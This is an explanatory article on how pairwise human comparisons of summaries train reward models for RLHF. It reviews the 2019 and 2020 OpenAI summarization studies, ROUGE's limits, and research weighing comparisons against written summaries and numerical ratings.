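# Pairwise comparisons of summaries as training data for reward models

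## What are summary comparisons used for?

A summary comparison is one person's judgment about which of two or more summaries of the same text is best. Researchers collect tens of thousands of these judgments and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a text and a summary and outputs a single number, which is higher for the summaries people tend to pick. That number then substitutes for human opinion in training another network to write summaries. Comparisons are also used to measure which of two summarization systems people prefer, by showing them one summary from each and counting their choices.

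Pairwise comparisons of summaries are used to train reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has become a standard way of fitting language models to what people want (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Summaries were among the early test cases for RLHF. Most of the groundwork came from two studies at the AI company OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

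### Many good summaries, no correct one

Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who is going on his first date the next day. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on actual dates. He met his date at a festival a few days ago, and they have friends in common. They plan to cycle half an hour to the beach, though they can't swim because of the weather. He is nervous and excited, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do there.

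The post has three summaries. In his own, the man writes that this is a first date after three years in a relationship, that they are going to the beach and that he is terrified, and he asks what to bring and do. A model trained to imitate summaries like his wrote that he is going to the beach on a date with a girl he met a few days ago, and included the same two questions. A model trained on people's comparisons of summaries wrote that his first ever date is tomorrow, that they are cycling to the beach, that he would like tips on what to do and bring, and that he is a bit nervous and excited.

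A labeler, someone paid to judge summaries, might see the post with any two of these summaries and have to choose the better one, which is not easy. The man's own version could suggest that he is returning to dating after a long relationship, which is not quite what the post says. The imitation model's summary omits that this is a first date, which is why he is asking. The third summary includes that and adds the bicycles, but it leaves out the festival, so a reader cannot tell that the two have already spent time together.

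Summarization researchers knew about this difficulty well before anyone trained on comparisons. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* built a grading method on the premise that no single best model summary exists. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues measured the difficulty in *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) by having people summarize 100 news articles, averaging about 17 sentences each, and highlight the sentences they had relied on. Each article had five readers. On average, 5.4 sentences per article were highlighted by at least one reader, and only 0.6 by three or more. All five readers agreed on roughly three sentences across all 100 articles.

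When the readers were instead given three questions to answer in their summaries, the number of sentences on which three or more agreed rose to 1.4. So some of the disagreement arose because the readers hadn't been told what the summary was for. But the experiment tested how people pick out source sentences. People who would write different summaries may still agree on which of two finished summaries is better, and training on comparisons depends on such agreement.

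### Imitation and word overlap

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To get a summary from a language model, one gives it the text and lets it continue. For Reddit posts, the input ends in "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read"), the usual label for a summary on that site.

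The older way to train a language model to summarize is by imitation. A dataset pairs each text with a human-written reference summary, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that summary. A model trained only this way is a supervised baseline. This training pulls the model towards the reference even though many other summaries would have been acceptable and the reference is not always good.

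Automatic scoring runs into the same trouble. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed to grade a summary by the words it shares with human-written references. He had a good practical reason: even a simple human grading of the entries at a large summarization contest would take over 3,000 hours. One common version, ROUGE-2, looks at pairs of adjacent words:

ROUGE-2 = (word pairs in the reference that also occur in the candidate) / (all word pairs in the reference)

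The man's own summary of the beach post, used as the reference, contains 20 adjacent word pairs. The imitation model's summary repeats 3 of them and the comparison-trained model's repeats 4, so they score only 0.15 and 0.20, though either would serve a reader well enough. The measure can also miss a reversal of meaning. Lin notes that if the reference is "police killed the gunman", then "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. His ROUGE-L, which credits words that come in the same order as in the reference, gives them 0.75 and 0.5.

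Kryściński and colleagues tested how closely ROUGE scores match human ratings, using the output of 13 summarization systems. Five people rated each summary for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence. Across all the systems together, the correlation between ratings and ROUGE scores never exceeded 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rank correlations were higher, at around 0.3. Lin had recommended using several references per text, since "there might exist multiple good summaries", but going from one reference to ten did not bring ROUGE closer to the human ratings.

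### The three steps of the 2020 study

In its plain-language account of the 2020 study, OpenAI says it chose summarization partly because a "good summary" is hard to define without human input. The method relies on people to choose between summaries, without asking them to define what makes one good. It starts with a supervised baseline trained to imitate Reddit summaries. This baseline is the first version of the policy, which in reinforcement learning means the network that produces the outputs. Here, the policy is the language model that writes the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), then repeated a series of steps.

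First, the researchers collected summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the supervised baseline and the reference summary that came with the post. They sent these in pairs to labelers, who followed written instructions to judge which was better.

The second step is to train the reward model. This network starts as a copy of the supervised baseline, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a next-token prediction. It scores both summaries in a pair, and training adjusts it so that the summary the labeler picked tends to score higher. The difference between the two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one summary to the other. Training includes no target scores for individual summaries. Because only the differences carry meaning, the researchers could put the zero point anywhere, and they set it at the average score of the reference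 summaries.

The third step is to train the policy. The policy writes summaries of posts, and the reward model scores each one when it is complete. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes summaries that received a high reward more likely, while limiting how much any single update can change the policy. The KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the supervised baseline. This keeps the policy from collapsing onto one way of writing and from producing kinds of summary that the reward model never saw in training.

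Labelers then judge summaries from the new policy, and the loop can start again. Stiennon and colleagues report a less orderly process, in which they kept revising their procedures as labels accumulated and chose which policies to sample from by what seemed best at the time. They trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, about 10,800 comparisons for the first model and about 65,000 for the last.

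The reward model is needed because people could not score enough summaries themselves. In step 3 the policy wrote a million summaries, each of which needed a score, but the labelers' thousands of hours of work produced only about 65,000 comparisons over the whole project. A network trained on those comparisons can score all million summaries, though it only approximates the labelers' judgments. Training also took a lot of computing, about 320 GPU-days for the larger policy, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days.

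### From video clips to text

The method of training on summary comparisons came from work on games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks where people can recognize the right behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. They said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers fitted a reward function to these answers and used reinforcement learning to train the program to maximize it, while continuing to collect judgments on new clips.

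According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from around 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip. Christiano and colleagues cite many earlier attempts to learn from human rankings. They scaled the approach up to deep neural networks and to tasks that needed far more practice than a person could watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

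Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language, using the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They tried four tasks: continuing a book passage in a cheerful tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles. Labelers picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two, so that each reading of the source gave information about more than one pair. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for the continuation tasks. The researchers used 60,000 for summarization, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

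Stiennon and colleagues dropped the style tasks, used larger models and changed how they worked with labelers. People preferred the summaries from their policies to the reference summaries more often than not. Developers later used the same sequence of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimizing a policy with PPO to train general-purpose assistants, beginning with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) don't use a separate reward model, but Liu and colleagues show that DPO uses the same kind of pairwise choices to train the policy directly.

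### The Reddit posts and the news articles

The TL;DR dataset, one of two that recur in this work, consists of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million posts and removed duplicates, posts that were too long for their models, posts on topics such as suicide, and all posts from forums that a general reader might not understand. That left 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, which needs no reference summaries. For the supervised baseline, they also required a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, partly to keep length from influencing the judgments, which left 123,169 posts. About two thirds of these are about relationships, which are a small part of what people might want summarized.

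The CNN/DM dataset is older and more widely used. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, along with the bullet-point highlights printed with them. They made reading tests by blanking out a name in a highlight and asking a model to fill it in. Summarization researchers later used the highlights as reference summaries.

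The highlights are not very good summaries. On a scale of 1 to 7, labelers in the 2020 study gave them an average of 5.54, and gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The opening sentences are longer, which accounts for much of the gap but apparently not all of it, since they would still score an estimated 5.68 if adjusted to the length of the highlights. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where the opening sentences scored at least three points higher. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point of the story, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. One likely cause is that editors write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. The opening sentences also do well because reporters put the main facts first. In a separate test by Kryściński and colleagues, readers found nearly 60% of the important material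 in the first third of an article.

Copying three sentences from a CNN/DM news article beats the human reference summary, which leaves little room to show that a training method works. Copying does poorly on Reddit posts, so Stiennon and colleagues trained on TL;DR and kept CNN/DM for testing whether the result carried over to news. The 64,832 comparisons they released are all between summaries of Reddit posts. News articles appear only in the accompanying evaluation data, where labelers rated one summary at a time.

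## Why choose between summaries instead of writing one?

People can usually choose between summaries faster than they can write one. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries also teaches it to match someone's wording, which is only loosely related to summarizing well. In the 2020 study, models trained on comparisons wrote much better summaries than models trained by imitation. Part of that advantage may be due to poor examples, because the imitation models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Comparisons still did better in later tests with better examples, at least when the model had first learned the basics by imitation.

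### What imitation training misses

Imitation training tries to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the reference summary. Suppose the reference for the beach post says "going to the beach". After "going to the", one model gives "beach" and "seaside" a probability of 0.5 each, and another gives "beach" and "cinema" 0.5 each. Both have a loss of −log 0.5, about 0.69, on "beach", even though the second model would name the wrong place half the time. Stiennon and colleagues object that this loss treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym alike.

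A model trained to imitate human summaries also learns to produce careless ones, because it minimizes its loss by producing each kind of summary as often as people wrote it. During training, it always predicts the next token after words that a person wrote, but when it writes a summary itself, it has to continue its own words. An odd choice early on can leave it with a beginning unlike anything in its training data.

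Changing the sampling method helps somewhat. Stiennon and colleagues had every model pick its most probable token at each step. This worked better than sampling more randomly, and it avoids many unlikely, careless continuations. Beam search, which keeps several partial summaries and looks for the one with the highest total probability, often improves quality too but can produce repetitive text.

Comparisons address these problems more directly, because labelers judge finished summaries, including the model's own. If one summary wrongly says the date took place in a cinema, the labeler can choose the other. But a choice between two summaries provides at most one bit of information, while a written summary specifies every word. Labelers also can't choose a good summary that no model has produced, which is one reason to start with imitation.

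### When judging is easier than writing

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, found that labelers took an average of 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries of a Reddit post and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal one. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found that comparisons for passages from novels were three times as fast to collect as written summaries. Much of the time for a comparison goes into reading the passage, so they often had labelers make up to three comparisons among three summaries of the same passage.

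Judging may also be easier for a network to learn than writing. Training a reward model first, then using it to train the policy, often works better in practice than training the policy directly on the same comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why, since the extra step can't add any information about what people prefer. They proved that both methods lead to the same policy under idealized conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences.

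Experiments on the TL;DR dataset tested several explanations for why training a reward model first can work better than training the summarizer directly on comparisons. The best supported was that a rule for recognizing a good summary can be simpler than a rule for writing one, and so easier to learn from limited data. Shortening the task until this difference disappeared also removed the advantage of training a reward model first. Both methods use comparisons, however, so the experiments don't show that comparisons are better than written examples.

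Comparing summaries is no longer easy when the source is long. To compare two summaries of a novel, a labeler has to read the novel, which is most of the work of writing a summary. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data this way would cost more than 50 times as much per item as their own method, which splits a book into short passages, summarizes each one, and then summarizes the summaries.

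Splitting the book creates a different problem, because a passage can be misleading without the text around it. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is inviting her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he was proposing marriage. A labeler who sees only the passage has no good way to catch the mistake.

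### The results of the 2020 study

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts with the reference summaries. Labelers preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on comparisons, but only 43% of the time when it came from a supervised model ten times that size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on comparisons, the figure was around 70%.

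Some of this was due to length. The policies had learned to write longer summaries than the references, and within the 48-token limit labelers tended to prefer longer ones. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. In symbols, it amounts to:

log [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)] = q(A) − q(B) + c · log(length of A / length of B)

Here q is a number fitted for each source of summaries, and c measures how much labelers favour length. If the two summaries are equally long, the last term is zero, and q(A) − q(B) gives the remaining preference. For the larger policy, that preference was about 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised baseline of the same size.

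The adjustment is rough because a single c treats extra words as worth the same whoever writes them. This seems not to hold for the study's ratings of news summaries, where an extra 100 characters went with a gain of 0.87 points on a 7-point scale for the larger policy but only 0.14 for the reference summaries. How much of the length effect to remove is also debatable, since a longer summary can be more informative.

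Labelers also rated Reddit summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The larger policy got a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised baseline and 23% for the reference summaries. It beat the baseline on all four scales, with the largest gain in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included. This only partly fits the argument against imitation, which is mostly about invented facts.

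One of the study's examples shows both effects. In the post, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other, so she has no shifts this week. The supervised baseline wrote that she had been scheduled for the wrong week, which is not in the post. It got 5 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 3 overall. The comparison-trained policy correctly wrote that she was not on the schedule, and got 7, 6 and 5. Her own summary, the reference, got 6 overall, the highest of the three.

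The improvement carried over to news. Without any training on news summaries, the larger policy averaged 5.25 overall on CNN/DM articles. The baseline trained to imitate Reddit summaries averaged 4.41, slightly less than the 4.6 of a same-sized model that had no summarization training and was only given some examples in its input. A model trained to imitate the news highlights averaged 5.4, but its summaries were much longer, at 300 characters against the policy's 175. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that their policy would have scored higher if its summaries had been longer. That is plausible, but few of them were close to 300 characters, so there is too little data to tell.

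### Why ROUGE could not replace the labelers

If ROUGE could identify the better summary, researchers could skip the labelers and train on ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often it scored the labeler's preferred summary higher. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so ROUGE could not match the labelers just by scoring the better model's summaries higher. It matched the labelers' choices about 57% of the time on pairs from the supervised baselines and about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on pairs from the comparison-trained policy. The table gives the figures for the 6.7-billion-parameter models.

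| How the summary was picked | Agreement with a labeler, supervised baseline | Agreement with a labeler, comparison-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| By another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| By the reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| The longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| The higher ROUGE score | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| The more probable summary under the supervised baseline | 54.3% | 47.3% |

The policy's summaries were harder to tell apart. Labelers agreed only about 60% of the time, with a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a flaw in ROUGE does not fully explain its decline. But the reward model still did better than chance, and even picking the longer summary worked better than ROUGE. The last row is relevant to imitation because imitation training raises the probability of a summary. Once the summaries were fairly good, people were no more likely to prefer those with a higher probability.

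ROUGE also failed as a training target. The researchers sampled N summaries, with N as high as 2,048, and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by a reward model, and at a much lower quality. People also clearly preferred the comparison-trained policies' summaries to those of the supervised baselines, even though the policies scored slightly lower on ROUGE.

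### Spending the same effort on writing

The 2020 results show that comparisons improved on a model that imitated Reddit users, but not that comparing was the best use of the labelers' time. A fair test would have paid the same labelers to spend the same hours writing summaries, then trained a supervised model on those. Stiennon and colleagues say this too, and explain that it would have been too expensive. At the speeds Scheurer and colleagues measured, labelers could have written about 20,000 summaries in the time needed for 65,000 comparisons. The supervised baseline already had far more examples than that, so the open question is how much the model would have gained from better ones.

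People can write better summaries than the Reddit references. When Scheurer and colleagues paid labelers to write new summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred these to the original posters' summaries 72% of the time. The new summaries were longer, averaging 41 tokens against 32.5, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a model that beats the Reddit references 61% or 70% of the time doesn't necessarily write better summaries than a careful person would.

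Wu and colleagues tested whether collecting comparisons works better than collecting more written summaries, using passages from novels. The same trained labelers wrote the summaries and made the comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 written summaries and then on about 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than a model trained on 20,000 written summaries. Since a comparison took a third as long as writing a summary, the mixed datasets needed about two thirds as many hours. This is the best evidence that comparisons are worth collecting even when the written summaries are good. But every model trained on comparisons had first been trained on thousands of written summaries, so the result supports using comparisons after written summaries, not in place of them.

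Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found a similar pattern with newer models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between written answers and comparisons, using DPO to train on the comparisons. Below about 1,000 examples, using only written answers worked best. As the budget grew, a larger share of comparisons usually worked better. On summarization, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them written answers.

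That result is less convincing for summaries because the written examples were again the Reddit authors' own, while the comparisons came from the carefully supervised labelers of the 2020 study, and the judge was a language model, GPT-4o. The main experiments also assumed that a written summary and a comparison cost the same. If writing costs more, the case for comparisons gets stronger, but the exact split of the budget may matter less. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found in simulations with Llama models that a wider range of splits came close to the best result as written examples became more expensive.

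By 2026, comparisons made by language models were often a cheaper alternative to human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models on either the human comparisons from the 2020 study or synthetic ones. Language models wrote the posts and summaries for the synthetic comparisons and chose the winners. The researchers priced a human comparison at $1.30, based on another project's labor costs, and a synthetic one at about two cents. On summarization, models trained on human comparisons never caught up with those trained on synthetic ones, even with a data budget of $13,000. The best Llama model trained on human comparisons beat the reference 59% of the time, compared with 72% for the best one trained on synthetic data.

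A language model also judged the results, which may favour models trained on another language model's choices. When two of the researchers checked 50 of the summary pairs, they agreed with each other on only 60%. The test is a reason to doubt that human comparisons are always the best use of money, but it doesn't compare choosing between summaries with writing them.

### Written feedback and edits

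A labeler can also explain what is wrong with a summary. Scheurer and colleagues asked each labeler to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post, describe the most important shortcoming of a third, and write an ideal summary. The researchers gave the written feedback to a language model, which produced five revisions of the criticized summary and selected the one that best followed the feedback. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate the selected revisions.

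Researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries. Evaluators then ranked summaries from each method, trained on 5,000 posts, against newly written human summaries.

| What the labelers provided | Seconds per post | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|---|
| Written summaries | 195.5 | 35.4% |
| Written feedback | 182.5 | 36.0% |
| Comparisons | 61.5 | 45.1% |
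| Written feedback and comparisons | 244 | 50.8% |

Comparisons gave the best result of any single method and took the least time. But the methods weren't tested on equal terms, because the 64 summaries came from a different model, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, and because sampling 64 summaries takes more computation for each final summary. The combined method gives a better idea of what comparisons add. It used the model trained on written feedback to produce the 64 summaries, and choosing among them with the reward model raised that model's result from 36.0% to 50.8%.

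Fine-tuning GPT-3 on summaries revised using written feedback worked about as well as fine-tuning it on human-written summaries, even though the human-written ones were better. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the revisions were easier to imitate, since GPT-3 assigned them higher probability even before fine-tuning. So paying for better examples may bring less improvement than one would hope in a model trained to imitate them.

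The feedback had a modest effect. Evaluators preferred a revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the model was just told to improve the summary, and 63.9% when it also had the labeler's comment. Choosing the best of five revisions raised this to 69.1%. An earlier paper by the same group, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), had reported roughly human-level summaries from 100 pieces of feedback. In the larger study, the method with 100 pieces did worse than the instruction-tuned model with no further training. The researchers had written the earlier feedback themselves, often saying what the new summary should include, while the later comments came from many labelers and varied much more.

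Labelers can also correct a summary directly. An edit shows which version is better and exactly where the two differ. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries that labelers had improved with as few changes as possible. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it.

When one summary is a small edit of the other, the pair needs different handling as training data from an ordinary comparison. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), on summaries of clinical notes, points out that when two versions are nearly identical, DPO rewards many words in the preferred one and penalizes the same words in the other. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, 2023) proposed SALT, which lines up the two versions. It makes the words they share and the words the editor added more likely, and the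 words the editor removed less likely. SALT outperformed DPO on human edits.

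## Why ask which summary is better instead of asking for a score?

Two people can agree about which summary is better and still give the summaries different scores, because a 7 means different things to them. Asking them to choose avoids that problem, and it still works when a labeler's standards change over months of work. In most direct tests, people were somewhat more consistent when choosing than when scoring, but the difference was often small, and in some tests scoring was more consistent. Scores also contain information that choices lack, and several groups have successfully trained reward models on scores.

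### The ratings OpenAI gave up

In an early version of the 2019 study, labelers rated texts from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues dropped this because people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and because good labelers were hard to tell from bad ones. Even two good labelers often put the texts in roughly the same order but gave them different scores, a difference the researchers call a noisy monotonic transform.

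Suppose two labelers, Anna and Ben, rate two summaries of the beach post. Anna gives the imitation model's summary 7 and the comparison-trained model's summary 8. Ben gives them 4 and 6. Both prefer the comparison-trained model's summary, but Anna's score for the worse summary is higher than Ben's score for the better one. If Anna had rated only the worse summary and Ben only the better one, a reward model trained on their scores would learn the wrong order.

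The usual remedy is to standardize the scores, using each labeler's average and standard deviation (a measure of how widely their scores vary):

standardized score = (score − labeler's average) / labeler's standard deviation

Standardizing turns Anna's scores into −1 and 1, and Ben's too. But any two different scores become −1 and 1, so the method needs many scores per labeler to be useful. It also assumes that labelers differ only in how generous they are and how much of the scale they use. If Anna gives three summaries 2, 7 and 8 and Ben gives them 2, 3 and 8, they agree on the order, but their standardized scores still differ. And if Ben got worse summaries than Anna, standardizing would wrongly raise his scores to her level.

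Ratings also made it easier for labelers to cheat. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, checked their work by mixing in questions on which trusted labelers had agreed. If most of the trusted ratings are 7 or 8, someone who enters 7 every time without reading will rarely be more than a point off. But when labelers choose the best of four summaries, someone who always picks the first will match only about a quarter of the trusted choices.

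Finally, the ratings drifted during training, because labelers adjusted to what the policy was writing at the time. A summary that earned a 7 at the start might earn only a 5 once labelers had got used to better ones. A reward model trained on all the ratings would then underestimate how much the summaries had improved. When a labeler compares two summaries, a change in standards affects both equally.

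Ziegler and colleagues cite these problems as the reason for their decision but give no figures for them, so it is unclear how much difference the decision made. They do report that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores in experiments on synthetic tasks.

### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two summaries provides at most 1 bit of information, while a rating from 1 to 10 can provide up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Rating both summaries could therefore provide about 6.6 bits. Ziegler and colleagues settled on a choice among four texts, which provides up to 2 bits, compared with about 13.3 for four ratings.

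A rating on a ten-point scale contains 3.3 bits only if the labeler uses all ten numbers equally often. Actual ratings contain less, and a labeler who only ever enters 7 or 8 provides at most 1 bit. Random variation also counts toward the total, so a labeler who chose each rating by rolling a ten-sided die would produce 3.3 bits per rating without providing any information about the summary.

A choice also doesn't show whether either summary is any good. If one summary of the beach post puts the date in a cinema and the other puts it at an airport, the labeler still has to pick one. This is less of a problem for training because the policy has to learn which summaries of a given post are better, and adding three points to the score of every summary of that post wouldn't change their ranking. But how much better one summary is than another does matter, because training weighs the reward against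 the KL penalty, and a single choice doesn't show the size of the difference.

Deciding whether a summarizer is good enough to use requires some kind of absolute judgment. Stiennon and colleagues used 1-to-7 ratings for this, alongside the comparisons. They relied on ratings for news articles because their policy's summaries were much shorter than those of the model trained on news highlights, so the two were difficult to compare directly. Ratings also let them plot quality against length. They say little about why they preferred comparisons for training, beyond a footnote that cites a study of dialogue systems.

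### Tests on words and summaries

Rating scales were a more obvious choice than comparisons at the time. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed 95 human evaluations in summarization papers from 2017 to 2019. Of these, 43 used rating scales, the most common method, and 32 used some form of ranking or pairwise choice.

One of the larger direct tests used single words and short phrases. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people judge how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. For the ratings, 20 people scored each term from −4 to 4. In best-worst scaling, people saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. The researchers then calculated a score for each term:

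score = % of times picked as most positive − % of times picked as most negative

They collected about 64,000 answers with each method. To measure reliability, they randomly split each method's answers in half and compared the scores calculated from each half. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers.

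The difference was much larger for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and only 0.17 with ratings. When people rated 180 terms a second time, between a few minutes and a few days later, they gave a different number 37% of the time. The study has no equivalent figure for best-worst scaling.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers counted two choices among four terms as one answer, the same as a rating of one term. They did not measure how much effort each took. The extra reading is trivial for words, but reading four summaries takes longer than reading one. However, someone who has to read the source text first may prefer to judge several summaries of it at once.

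Steen and Markert had people judge five summaries of each of 100 CNN/DM articles, either by rating each summary from 1 to 7 or by ranking all five from best to worst. People judged coherence in one test and repetition in the other, neither of which requires reading the article. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design, but people judged whether a summary's facts match the article, which does require reading it. It compared ratings from 1 to 5 with best-worst scaling, on CNN/DM and on XSum, a dataset of online articles with one-sentence summaries.

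Both studies report two measures of reliability. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much people agree about individual summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Split-half reliability measures whether the summarization systems get similar average scores in two halves of the data.

| What people judged | Alpha, ratings | Alpha, ranking or best-worst | Split-half, ratings | Split-half, ranking or best-worst |
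|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, CNN/DM | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, CNN/DM | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Factual consistency, CNN/DM | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Factual consistency, XSum | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Split-half reliability is the more useful measure for evaluating systems, and it doesn't clearly favor either method. Alpha is more relevant to a reward model, which has to learn which of two individual summaries is better. Ranking and best-worst scaling had the higher alpha in three of the four tests.

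Repetition was the exception. Most summaries didn't repeat themselves, and most of the ratings were 7. The ranking task did not allow ties, so people had to put equally good summaries in some order, and several told the researchers that this was difficult. For coherence, ranking produced reliable results with less working time than rating did, but for repetition it needed more time to match the reliability of ratings.

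The CNN/DM result for factual consistency seems to contradict this. There too, most ratings were at the top of the scale, and the four models' averages were all between 3.86 and 4.02 out of 5. Yet best-worst scaling did much better than ratings. Tang and colleagues suggest that having to choose made people look for differences they would otherwise have ignored. The task was also easier than a full ranking, since nobody had to order the two middle summaries. Neither study tested whether that explains the different results.

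Tang and colleagues also tried restoring some of the missing information. When people picked the best and worst summaries and then rated the difference between them on a three-point scale, alpha on CNN/DM rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Extending the ordinary rating scale from five points to ten raised alpha from 0.04 to 0.13 on CNN/DM and from 0.22 to 0.30 on XSum.

### Training on ratings

Consistency matters mainly because it affects what a model can learn. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, trained a reward model on ratings at about the same time as the 2019 OpenAI study. They used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DM articles. Five people had rated each summary as −1, 0 or 1, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

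They then trained reward models in two ways. The first used regression to predict each summary's average rating. The second converted the ratings of each article's five summaries into ten pairwise comparisons and trained on those. The comparison method generally worked better.

A model trained to predict scores can have a small error and still rank summaries in the wrong order. Suppose two summaries have average ratings of 0.4 and 0.5. A model that scores them 0.5 and 0.4 has a squared error of only 0.01 on each, while a model that scores them 0 and 0.1 has a squared error of 0.16 on each. Regression favours the first model, although only the second would pick the better summary.

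Böhm and colleagues used the learned reward to train summarizers by reinforcement learning. People rated the resulting summaries higher than those from systems trained by imitation or trained to maximize ROUGE. So researchers can collect ratings and still train on comparisons. Averaging five people's ratings reduces the effect of how any one person uses the scale, but requires paying for five judgments of each summary.

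The best evidence for training on ratings comes from a translation study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018). It used 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen people rated the 800 translations individually on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between the translations in each pair or said they had no preference. An earlier attempt to train a translation system on 148,000 star ratings from an online shop had failed, apparently because the ratings were unreliable. This time the raters were university students who knew both languages well.

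People agreed with each other about equally under both methods, with an alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. Standardizing each person's ratings raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28. People were more consistent with their own earlier answers when choosing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. They found choosing only slightly easier, giving it 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant very easy, against 4.8 for rating.

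The researchers trained one reward model on the standardized ratings and another on the choices, then tested how well each model's scores predicted the number of edits new translations needed to match a human reference. The absolute correlation was 0.22 for the ratings-based model and 0.13 for the choice-based model. Reinforcement learning with the ratings-based model also improved the translation system more. It raised the system's score on BLEU, a word-overlap measure similar to ROUGE, from 27.0 to 28.1, compared with 27.8 for the choice-based model.

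Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated feedback calculated from reference translations, which has no human inconsistency, and the model trained on ratings had an even larger advantage. The result with human feedback therefore doesn't show that people give better information when they rate. Ratings may have done better partly because 800 translations yield 800 ratings but only 400 choices. Both tests also measured success by similarity to a reference translation, which is a poor measure of quality for summaries and may be a poor one for translations too.

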